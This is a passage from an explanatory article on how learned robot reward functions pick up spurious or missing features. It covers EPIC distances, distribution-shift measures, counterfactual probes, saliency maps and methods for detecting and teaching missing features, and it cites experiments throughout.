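| Clean labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |

It is obvious on either set that the food features are missing. A distance of 0.684 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06 with the true reward, so a researcher could have rejected this reward before training a policy on it. Random actions presumably spill food often, so the true reward would vary in the training data in ways the remaining features can't explain.

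The reward trained on noisy labels looks better than the one trained on clean labels when both are evaluated on the reward-learning data, but worse on the optimisation data. The gaps are only about 0.02 in correlation on each set and come from three seeds, though a comparison of two network sizes followed the same pattern. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the reward-learning data (0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller one) but further away on the optimisation data (0.707 against 0.598).

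A distance computed on recorded data can therefore expose a missing feature if the feature varies in those data and no other feature in the set can substitute for it. The mug's laptop feature fails the second condition in the training layout, where "right side" can substitute for it. To expose a faulty reward on states the robot hasn't visited, the researcher needs transitions from those states. Collecting them by optimising a policy removes much of the reason to use EPIC, because a researcher with a trained policy and a known true reward can measure regret directly.

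These results seem to conflict with a claim by Gleave and colleagues that EPIC is robust to the choice of coverage distribution. They measured how far four learned rewards were from the true reward in the maze task, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the ranking stayed the same. But their two bad rewards were at least five times as far from the true reward as their two good ones, so changes of that size couldn't make a bad reward look better than a good one. The distances for Tien and colleagues' noisy and clean rewards differ by a factor of only about 1.2 or 1.3, so a much smaller change could reverse their order.

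Gleave and colleagues report one exception, a reward they altered near a remote spot. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on the random policy's transitions, 0.00005 on the expert's and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and give the mixture as a good example. Tien and colleagues' reward-learning data already mixed expert and random actions, yet the noisy reward still did better than the clean one. Such a mixture mostly covers the behavior of an expert that sometimes acts at random, which may not include spinning an arm as fast as possible.

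Switching to another distance may not solve this. Tien and colleagues suggest trying DARD, which uses a model of the environment to avoid physically impossible transitions. But Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is also sensitive to coverage, because the transitions it samples stay close to those in the data.

### Measuring the shift

The difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets later is known as distribution shift. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* analyses it mathematically for the case where optimising the learned reward is what causes it. Tien and colleagues measure the shift with a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a finite set of state-action pairs, with probability p in the reward-learning data and q during optimisation, it is

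shift = Σ (p − q) log(p/q).

The shift is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the arm spins fast in 1% of the reward-learning data and 90% of the optimisation data, and nothing else changes, the shift is about 6. Continuous states are too numerous to list p and q for each one, so Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, using 50 trajectories of each. The classifier's log-odds are an estimate of log(p/q).

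In Feeding, the estimated shift was 4.7 with all features. Noisy labels raised it to 13.2, and hiding the food features raised it to 45.7. In Itch Scratching, it was 8.6 with the "scratched" feature and 15.6 without it. The calculation needs a trained policy but no true reward, so an engineer can use it in a simulator even when nobody can write down what the person wants.

But the size of the shift does not reliably measure how bad the reward is. Removing the distractors from Feeding raised the shift from 4.7 to 7.0, though it made little difference to how well the policy performed. In Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels gave a slightly smaller shift than perfect ones, 6.7 against 7.4. A robot that learns to do the task better than anyone in the recordings will also behave differently from the training data. A large shift is a good reason to ask the person about the robot's new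 behaviour, since their earlier answers provide little information about it.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for straying from the data by subtracting a constant multiple of the estimated divergence from the learned reward. None of the four constants they tested, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and performance got even worse. They had trained the classifier that estimates the divergence before the policy started learning, and they didn't update it afterwards. They attribute the failure to the robot finding behaviour that exploited errors in both the classifier and the learned reward. Other versions of the penalty might still work.

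Tien and colleagues also tried adding new preference comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and continued training the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a related problem in small grid worlds, where the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps of training with preferences.

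Retraining the reward has worked better for language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. It significantly outperformed the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Computing the weights requires the probability that the original policy would produce each example, which is seldom available for recordings of people moving a robot arm. Reweighting also adds no information about behaviour that is missing from the examples.

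### How general is the problem?

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit reward misidentification, so their results can't show how common it is. They also used synthetic trajectories and labels, and only three seeds. However, the main experiment favored the learner by giving it 52,326 correct answers. Few people would answer that many questions, even with some mistakes.

They also report an exception, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. With 780 pairs, the learned reward still ranked the wrong policy higher. With 52,326 pairs, it correctly scored the expert (816) above the policy trained on that reward (191). The policy's success rate was still 33%, compared with 86% for the expert, because the optimiser had failed, although the success rates alone would suggest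 that the reward was at fault.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reports similar failures in grid worlds, using six tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. In some tasks, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples while the robot moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded robots go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, but a robot can get still water by stopping anywhere.

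Standard preference learning learned the intended goal with some random seeds and the spurious one with others. The mug example has the same ambiguity when the feature set includes both the laptop and the right side. On a task with lava, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five seeds. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that selects the most informative trajectories and sorts them into a complete ranking, which raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. This method had the highest average on most of the tasks, though the statistical evidence was weak.

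In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate a robot's progress from video and used the estimates to speed up learning on four simulated manipulation tasks. With progress labels alone, the success rate averaged 19.6% over training. Adding preferences between whole trajectories left it at 19.4%. Adding comparisons within a trajectory, such as rating progress lower after the robot drops a cup than before, raised it to 36.7%. The robot needs to know at each step whether something went wrong, and a preference between whole trajectories doesn't indicate when that happened.

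Nie and colleagues also found that the network with the most correct within-trajectory comparisons wasn't the most useful. A network trained further on these comparisons alone got 59% of them right on held-out failures, versus 54% for one that also used progress labels. But its output varied by only about 0.002 over a trajectory, too little to guide the robot, and policies trained with it did worse on all four tasks. These experiments are weaker evidence of misidentification than Tien and colleagues' study, because the estimates were used only as potential-based shaping on top of the true task reward. A poor estimate could therefore slow learning but not change which policy was best.

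By contrast, *Robometer* (2026) reports that adding preferences and recordings of failures improved a robot reward model's scores on offline tests, including Kendall's tau, and that policies trained with the improved model then learned faster on both tasks tested. To compare learning speed, the researchers picked tasks on which a simple success signal eventually gives nearly 100% success, so the results don't show whether better offline scores would prevent a robot from learning the wrong behaviour.

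Low accuracy is still a useful warning. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, tests three recent models. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks, but came close to random guessing on more complex ones. On videos of real robots failing, all three gave rising rewards during the failure. These results are enough to show that the rewards are unsafe to optimise, without training a policy.

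High accuracy is more informative when the test pairs differ from the training pairs in the right way. Hwang and colleagues found that their rewards lost much of their near-perfect accuracy when object colours were swapped. They also compared four learning methods on another set of simulated tasks, where policy success had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on pairs from outside the training distribution.

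## How can counterfactual changes expose a spurious feature?

Swapping the objects' colours exposes a reward that depends on colour, because it breaks a correlation that held in every training pair. An engineer can test any suspect feature the same way, by changing it while keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the recovered reward responds as it should. This test, called a counterfactual probe, doesn't require a trained policy, and the right response is often obvious even when nobody can write down the true reward.

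### Moving the laptop

Suppose an engineer suspects that the reward −(length) − 10(right side) depends on the side of the table rather than on the laptop. The engineer can test this by making two edits to the training recording of path b, which runs on the left and stays clear of the laptop.

| Edit | Change in true return | Change in recovered return |
|---|---|---|
| Move the laptop under path b | −10 | 0 |
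| Move path b to the right and the laptop to the left | 0 | −10 |

The recovered reward responds incorrectly to both edits. The engineer needs both edits because a reward that is zero everywhere passes any test in which the reward should not change, and a reward that responds to the laptop may also respond to the side.

When a reward splits the penalty between laptop and side, an edit can also measure s, the laptop's share of the penalty. Moving the laptop under path b lowers the recovered return by 10s. The robot takes the correct path in deployment only if s is above 0.4, so this edit must lower the return by more than 4.

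For a weighted sum, the engineer could learn the same thing by reading the weights. Probes are more useful for neural networks, where no single weight shows how much the reward depends on a feature.

*DynaCF* (2026), which tests reward models for language models, gives formulas for recording the results. Let A be the preferred item, B the rejected one, and A′ an edited version of A. The margins before and after the edit are

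m = R(A) − R(B) and m′ = R(A′) − R(B).

The change is |m − m′|, and the preference flips if m′ is negative. In the mug task, moving path b to the right and the laptop to the left lowers b's recovered return from −6 to −16, so its margin over each of the other three paths changes by 10. Path b now loses to a (−14) and c (−8) but still beats d (−17), so two of the three preferences flip, whereas none would flip under the true reward.

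The size of the change depends on the reward's arbitrary scale, so the engineer should divide it by something like the range of recorded returns, which is 11 here. The share of flips doesn't need this correction, but it misses changes too small to reverse the order of a pair.

These formulas can count a pair as a flip even if the reward already ranked it wrongly before the edit, so flips should be counted only among pairs that it ranked correctly. *DynaCF* also sets the sensitivity to zero where no valid edit exists, which makes untested pairs look robust.

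A robot can choose its path but not where the laptop is, so the most relevant comparison is between two paths in the same edited scene. For example, a reward that adds a bonus of 3 whenever the laptop is on the left changes every return in that scene without changing any decision. In the mug task, moving the laptop to the left should flip the preference between a and b, but under the recovered reward it doesn't.

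Ngui and colleagues use the same kind of edit to teach a reward. A person moves objects in extended reality while the robot's motion replays unchanged, until that motion becomes acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so only the moved objects can explain why the motion became acceptable. The person can also change an object's attributes, for example by filling an empty cup.

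The model that learned most consistently from these edits represents the arm's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop 10 cm to the left looks the same as moving the arm 10 cm to the right. An older method failed because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. If an edit doesn't change the reward, the engineer should therefore check whether it changes the reward's inputs.

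### Cubes with swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues ran a larger version of the colour test in simulation. A robot had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing. In every comparison, the trajectory labelled as preferred handled the larger cube and the other handled the smaller one.

They tested each reward on new pairs with the original colours and on pairs with the colours swapped. On the swapped pairs, a reward that depends only on size scores 1, one that depends only on colour scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over three seeds. "State" means the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, and "images" means it received camera frames.

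| Task and inputs | Standard method, original colours | Standard method, swapped | Standard method trained on four tasks, swapped | ReCouPLe trained on four tasks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, state | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| Pushing, state | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Placing, state | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.880 |
| Pulling, state | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.860 |
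| Picking, images | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Pushing, images | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Placing, images | 0.980 | 0.460 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pulling, images | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

With images, standard preference learning falls from 0.833 to 0.167 on picking and to 0.053 on pulling. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the reward follows colour. With state inputs, picking falls to 0.540 but pushing only to 0.987, even though size and colour were also perfectly correlated in the pushing training data. So a correlation in the training data doesn't show that the reward depends on it, and each recovered reward needs its own test.

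ReCouPLe, Hwang and colleagues' method, also asks for the reason behind a preference, such as "the cube is larger". A network turns a trajectory into a vector of learned features φ(τ). A frozen language model turns the task description into weights θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is θ·φ(τ), a weighted sum again, but the method splits the features into a part along the reason and a remainder:

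φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training fits the preferences using only θ·φ∥, the part of the reward along the reason. It also penalises any difference in θ·φ⊥ between the two trajectories, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice. A third term limits θ·φ∥'s share of the total reward. Without the penalty on θ·φ⊥, average accuracy on the swapped pairs fell from 0.878 to 0.745 in the four-task setting. When several reasons matter, a looser version only encourages θ·φ∥ to account for more of the reward difference than θ·φ⊥ does.

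In picking, a network could satisfy all three terms by representing redness along ψ, so the reason alone doesn't guarantee that the network learns size. But the method uses the same ψ for tasks in which the larger cube is blue, and only size predicts the preference in all of them. All the reported results for ReCouPLe come from training on at least two tasks. Some of the gain also comes from task variety, since training the standard method on all four tasks raised its image-based picking score from 0.167 to 0.533 without any reasons.

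Reasons helped more than additional comparisons with the same confounding. With two tasks and state inputs, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the standard method's accuracy on swapped picking from 0.573 to 0.693. ReCouPLe reached 0.783 with 1,000 comparisons, only a quarter of which came with a reason. However, all the reasons were synthetic, and people's explanations may be vaguer or wrong.

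Background colour caused the same failure. In the training data for one pushing task, preferred trajectories had a blue background and rejected ones had a grey one. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, standard preference learning scored 0.233 and the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 0.793.

### Does the shifted score predict success?

Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.924 between accuracy on shifted pairs and policy success, but the evidence for it is limited. The shift was a new task rather than swapped colours, and they don't state the sample size. If there were only four points, one for each reward model, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

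They also report an average rank correlation of 0.933. Three rankings of four models would produce that average if two were perfect and the third had one neighbouring pair swapped, so there may have been more than four data points. Accuracies on the new task ranged only from 0.547 to 0.663, and each has a standard error of about 0.05 because there were 100 test pairs.

Policies trained in the colour-swapped scenes provide more direct evidence. They succeeded more often with rewards learned by ReCouPLe than with the alternatives, especially on picking and pulling, where image-based rewards had also tracked colour most strongly.

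Chen and colleagues also train a policy every time in their grid-world tests. In a task called Fetch, the robot has to pick up a key. Most keys in the training scenes are yellow and most other objects aren't, but in the test scenes both can have any colour. Since the robot acts on the learned reward, a spurious feature shows up as lower return. The benchmark measures how prone a learning method is to such errors, but it can't show that a particular reward an engineer has already learned for another task is free of them.

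In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, moving obstacles sometimes stop the robot away from the goal, so the water in its glass settles there too. They expected these accidental counterexamples to help the learner discover that still water isn't the goal. But standard preference learning had an average return of 7.2 with a standard deviation of 6.6 over five seeds, so a few accidental counterexamples weren't enough to make it reliable.

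### Putting the wrong drawer back

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits the instruction or the simulated scene, because a reward that takes video as input has no "drawer" variable to edit. The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and opening the upper drawer instead counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward is the probability of success that Robometer, a robot reward model, estimates from eight frames and the instruction.

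They first changed only the instruction and scored the same 3,584 recordings again.

| Instruction | Mean score, middle drawer opened | Mean score, upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Asking for the top drawer should have reversed the order of the two scores, but the score for opening the middle drawer rose instead. The reward depends on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. It almost disappears when the instruction asks for a cup.

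The other probe changes the scene instead of the instruction. After each run, Luo and colleagues put every drawer that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, leave the robot and the middle drawer unchanged, then render the frames again and score them. Over 512 runs of the initial policy, the mean score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Most of the reward for the wrong-object failures therefore came from the movement of the wrong drawer.

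Training policies on the edited reward confirmed this. With the original reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. With the edited reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, which is within the margin of error. Rendering the frames again without resetting the drawers still increased the failures, so the rendering itself wasn't responsible for the improvement. On a real arm, policies trained on the original reward had wrong-object failures in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on the edited reward. The interval for that difference is wide, from about 3 to 23 points.

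### From saliency maps to edits

Engineers often need help choosing which feature to edit. A saliency map can help by showing how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each input, usually measured by the gradient. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, which they believed was the first use of neural network interpretability methods on learned reward functions.

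In one grid world, the robot gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. Computing this reward requires the image before the move to locate the goal and the image after the move to check whether the robot covers it. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward used a shortcut, giving 1 whenever the second image showed no goal block, since the robot hides the block by standing on it.

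They tested this guess with handmade scenes. When they removed the goal, the reward was close to 1 instead of 0. When they added a second goal and put the robot on one of the two, the reward was close to 0 instead of 1. The map had helped them form the guess, and the edits showed what the reward was computing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) similarly concludes that saliency maps for game-playing policies are useful for exploring, but that the explanations people draw from them need testing.

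A failed probe doesn't prove the robot will fail. Policies trained on this faulty reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The extra goal lowered the rewards, but reaching a goal still scored slightly more than not reaching one. The same faulty reward would be disastrous in a world with an object that removed the goals, because the robot would head for that object.

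The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The learned reward relied on the score displayed on the screen, and it became much noisier when Michaud and colleagues removed the display. Yet with the display removed, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 58% as high as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present.

Some changes in the output, such as those from potential shaping, can't affect behaviour. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) suggests converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before inspecting it, which often made the reward significantly easier to understand.

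### Letting a language model choose what shouldn't matter

Checking every input by hand is slow, so *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do part of the work. The robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. The language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

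During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward. If mⱼ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise in its j-th number, the penalty for a state is

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |R(s⁽ʲ⁾) − R(s)|.

The same idea works as a test. The researchers added noise to the irrelevant numbers in recordings from a real robot and measured the variance of the reward. *Masked IRL* gave lower variance than the other methods, as expected, since its training penalises nearly the same quantity. Its lower regret is more persuasive. To measure regret, the researchers compared the recorded trajectory that each reward scored highest with the truly best one. Regret was 44.8% lower than for a method that used the instruction without masks, and 59.4% lower when the masks were perfect.

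The test depends on accurate masks. With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. The test would not detect a reward's dependence on those. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", the model missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and the test would penalise a correct reward for depending on them.

### Who decides how the reward should respond?

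These probes don't require a numerical true reward, but someone has to know what the right response is. A yes-or-no judgement is often enough.

| Probe | Judgement needed |
|---|---|
| Swap the colours of two cubes | Which cube the robot should handle |
| Move the laptop under a path | Which of two paths is now better |
| Change the instruction | Which recording fits the new instruction |
| Put unnamed objects back | Which objects the task doesn't involve |
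| Add noise to masked inputs | Which inputs don't matter |

In their tests, Chen and colleagues instead score the trained policies with a known true reward. Someone who doesn't know the true reward could judge the policies by watching them.

A yes-or-no judgement gives the direction of the right response but not its size. To find the size, the engineer can look for two paths that a person finds equally good. If a path of length 4 with two steps over the laptop is exactly as good to them as a path of length 14 that avoids it, they are treating those two steps as equal to 10 units of length. Ngui and colleagues plan a similar method, in which a person edits a scene until the robot's motion is only just acceptable.

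People can also be wrong about what doesn't matter. If a household uses red lids for hot drinks, a reward that responds to lid colour may be correct. Before treating a response as an error, the engineer should ask someone who knows the task whether there is a reason for it.

### Impossible edits and features that move together

Changing one number in a feature vector can produce a vector that no real path matches. For example, "right side" depends on the path, so it can't change while every other feature stays the same. This doesn't matter if the reward is a weighted sum, because each feature's weight is the same everywhere. But a neural network may return an arbitrary value for an input so unlike its training data.

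The same problem affects a common test in statistics, which shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that shuffling can create records of retired children and of people who graduated from high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that such tests mislead when a flexible model is trained on correlated features. The noise in *Masked IRL* has this flaw too. Nine of its 19 numbers form a rotation matrix, and changing one of them alone generally gives a matrix that isn't a rotation.

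*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) avoids impossible inputs by comparing the average rewards of two partial trajectories that can both occur in the environment. An engineer can also change the scene in a simulator or on a real table, then recompute the features.

Restricting edits to combinations that resemble the recorded data is too strict. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features. In the mug's training layout, the side never varies while contact with the laptop stays fixed, so a test limited to recorded combinations finds no effect of either feature. The test needs a scene with the laptop on the left, which is possible but absent from the recordings.

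Ordinary shuffling has the opposite problem. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that it can assign importance to an irrelevant feature that is correlated with others, however much test data there is. This importance is misleading about what the true outcome depends on, but it may be useful for checking a particular reward, because in a linear model a feature has nonzero importance only if its fitted weight is nonzero. The robot will optimise the fitted reward, including that weight, whether or not the true reward has it.

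Correlated features can also undermine an attempt to fix a reward. Luo and colleagues tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed drawer moved by more than 1 mm. Of the initial policy's 88 successful runs, 85 had moved another drawer by more than that, so the rule gave nearly every success zero reward. Training with it cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 runs.

Detecting a relevant feature in the wrong form requires edits at several values. Suppose the true reward rises with |x|, where x is the mug's signed offset, but the recovered reward rises with x. Moving the mug from 10 to 20 cm on the right raises both rewards, so that edit doesn't reveal the error. Moving it from 10 to 20 cm on the left raises the true reward but lowers the recovered one. The signed spoon position in the Feeding task was an error of this kind. A mask wouldn't catch it, because x is relevant and the test would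 leave it unchanged.

### Confounders that nobody has named

The probes so far all test a feature that someone already suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when no one has a suspicion to test. They trained image classifiers on data in which a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background indicated one of the classes. To confirm that a model used the signal, they ran a counterfactual probe in which they added the signal to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time.

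The researchers could run this probe only because they had planted the signal. Three kinds of explanation method, including saliency maps, were ineffective at revealing the problem to someone who didn't know what to look for, and the blurred background was especially hard to find. Some maps also wrongly suggested that a model relied on a signal.

In a study with 200 people, none of the tested explanation methods helped participants detect a model's reliance on spurious signals unless the researchers had told them about possible signals. Even then, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and it helped only with visible signals. The study used image classifiers, but a camera-based robot reward can come to depend on the background just as easily. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some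 explanation methods and proposes a way to compare how well they detect signals that nobody has specified in advance.

An engineer can look for possible spurious features by listing the properties that separate preferred trajectories from rejected ones in the training data. In the mug's training layout, every path on the left side of the table is preferred to every path on the right, so this search would find the side of the table. It can't find a property that nobody recorded, such as the lighting in the room while people demonstrated the good paths.

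## How can a missing feature be noticed without knowing the true reward?

A counterfactual probe tests a feature that somebody already suspects. People's behavior can give evidence of a missing feature even if nobody has thought of it. If a person keeps acting in ways that no weighting of the robot's features can explain, they probably care about something the features don't measure.

### Certain about the wrong weights

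Many learning methods keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of a single best guess. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as data arrive:

P(w | data) ∝ P(data | w) P(w).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so new data can only shift probability from some weights to others. The calculation compares the weights with one another but does not test whether any of them is good enough.

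Suppose a person demonstrates path b, the best one in the mug's training layout, 1,000 times to a robot whose only feature is length. Path b has a length of 6, slightly below the average of 6.25 for the four paths, so the best-fitting weight is about −0.11. The standard error is only 0.02, which leaves almost no uncertainty about the weight, and the robot takes the shortest path, a, straight over the laptop. The person chose path b every time, but with this weight the model gives it a probability of just 25%, barely better than a random choice among the four paths.

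### How rational does the person look?

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this kind of poor fit into a number that they call situational confidence. They start from the usual model of an imperfect demonstrator, which in full is

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(τ′)),

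where the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen. Most methods fix β, the demonstrator's apparent rationality, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights:

P(w, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | w, β) P(w, β).

If the features can explain a demonstration, some weights w make it look close to optimal, and the most probable β for those weights is high. Otherwise, the person looks almost random whatever the weights are, so the robot flags a possible missing feature when the most probable β is below a threshold for every w. The weight vector must have length 1. Otherwise, doubling w and halving β would give the same probabilities, and the size of β would mean nothing.

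When length is the robot's only feature, the best β is 0.11. When the features are {length, steps over laptop} and their weights are in the true ratio, path b has a probability of 88% at β = 5.1 and 98% at β = 10.2. Because the person always chooses b, the estimate of β then rises to the highest value in the robot's range.

A real arm has too many possible trajectories to add up, so Bobu and colleagues approximated the sum with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for random weights. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people then guided a seven-jointed arm, which held a coffee cup, from a shelf to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

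When the instruction was to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When it was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a distance the features don't measure, β was low for all weights. The method should produce both results, but it made errors in two other scenarios.

In one of them, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from such a path the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the feature set seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly even though it contained the right feature. The robot did identify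 that feature when it used all twelve demonstrations together. Four scenarios are too few to estimate how often a missed feature or a false alarm occurs in practice.

### Pushes that the features can't explain

People also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves, and the robot then has to react almost immediately. Bobu and colleagues' shortcut for this case assumes that someone who wants to change a known feature will do it without wasted effort. The robot measures the push u, computes the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

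β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort.

Suppose that height above the table is the only feature, the push is a force in three dimensions, and λ = 1. If a person pushes with 4 units downwards and 1 sideways, the gentlest push with the same effect on height is 4 units downwards. The squared sizes of the two pushes differ by 1, so β = 1.5. If a second person pushes with 4 units downwards and 3 sideways, the difference is 9 and β drops to 0.17, so this person probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

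Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 more people whose aims they knew, to learn which values of β count as low. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The robot then used these recordings to estimate the probability that its features explained a new push, and changed its weights less when that probability was low.

A user study with 12 participants compared this rule with one that learns fully from every push. When people corrected something outside the feature set, the new rule brought the robot's feature totals significantly closer to the desired ones (p = 0.001). When they corrected a known feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. The new rule only kept the robot from drawing false conclusions about the features it had, and the robot still didn't learn what people wanted when the feature was missing, such as an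 upright cup.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets a person teach it that feature directly. When β is low, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

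The feature's value should fall steadily along each trace, so any two states on a trace give a comparison. A neural network learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, using the feature's value at each state instead of a trajectory's return. Extra pairs between traces encourage all traces to start at the same value and end at the same value. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them. Many of these overlap, so they contain far less information than 7,500 separate answers.

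In three tasks on a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues withheld one relevant feature and compared their method, which learns the missing feature from feature traces, with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. The demonstrations contained 61 states on average and the traces 39, but the traces gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, including at states far from the training examples. In a simulated study, 12 people new to the method taught features less accurate than an expert's, though the difference wasn't significant. Rewards built on these features still beat those learned from demonstrations an expert gave on the physical robot.

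The participants knew which feature to teach because the researchers had described it to them. But a person who pushes the arm away out of unease may not be able to say what was wrong, let alone demonstrate it in ten clean traces. Spurious correlations also made it hard to train on both positions and orientations as raw inputs, so each feature was learned from only one of the two. Someone therefore had to know whether the missing feature concerned the cup's position or its tilt.

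### Features proposed by a language model

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human teacher with a language model. Its method, ALGAE, starts with a single feature, distance to the goal. It fits weights to the demonstrations, finds the best trajectory for those weights and compares it with a demonstration. If the two differ too much, GPT-4o receives both trajectories with a description of the task, names a feature that would explain the difference and writes code to compute it. ALGAE adds this feature to the set and repeats the process.

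The table shows results for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup after the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the robot's trajectory was as good as the best one under the true reward, and 0 means it was as bad as the worst. The middle column gives scores for a language model that proposed all its features at once from the task description, without seeing a contrast.

| Relevant feature | ALGAE | Features from the description alone | Reward learned from the raw state |
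|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Distance from person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The contrast helped a lot with the laptop but hardly at all with the person. These results are averages over three random seeds, and several of the smaller differences are within about two standard errors.

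ALGAE's stopping rule matters most for detecting a missing feature. In simulation, the loop ends when the robot's trajectory is close to the demonstration in the true features, which nobody has in practice. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is behaving as desired.

Even with a human judge, the loop can stop too early. For the mug in the training layout, a robot whose only feature is path length takes path a, while the person demonstrates path b. The paths differ in which side of the table they follow and in how many steps pass over the laptop, and adding either feature makes the robot choose b. A language model would probably propose the laptop feature, because its training text includes the fact that coffee damages electronics. But if it proposed the side of the table, the robot's path would match the demonstration and the loop would end with the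 laptop feature still missing.

### Missing, or only neglected?

By 2026, some of this research had moved to underspecified features, such as the distance to the laptop when a demonstrator concentrates on keeping the cup upright. These features are already in the set, so better data can be enough.

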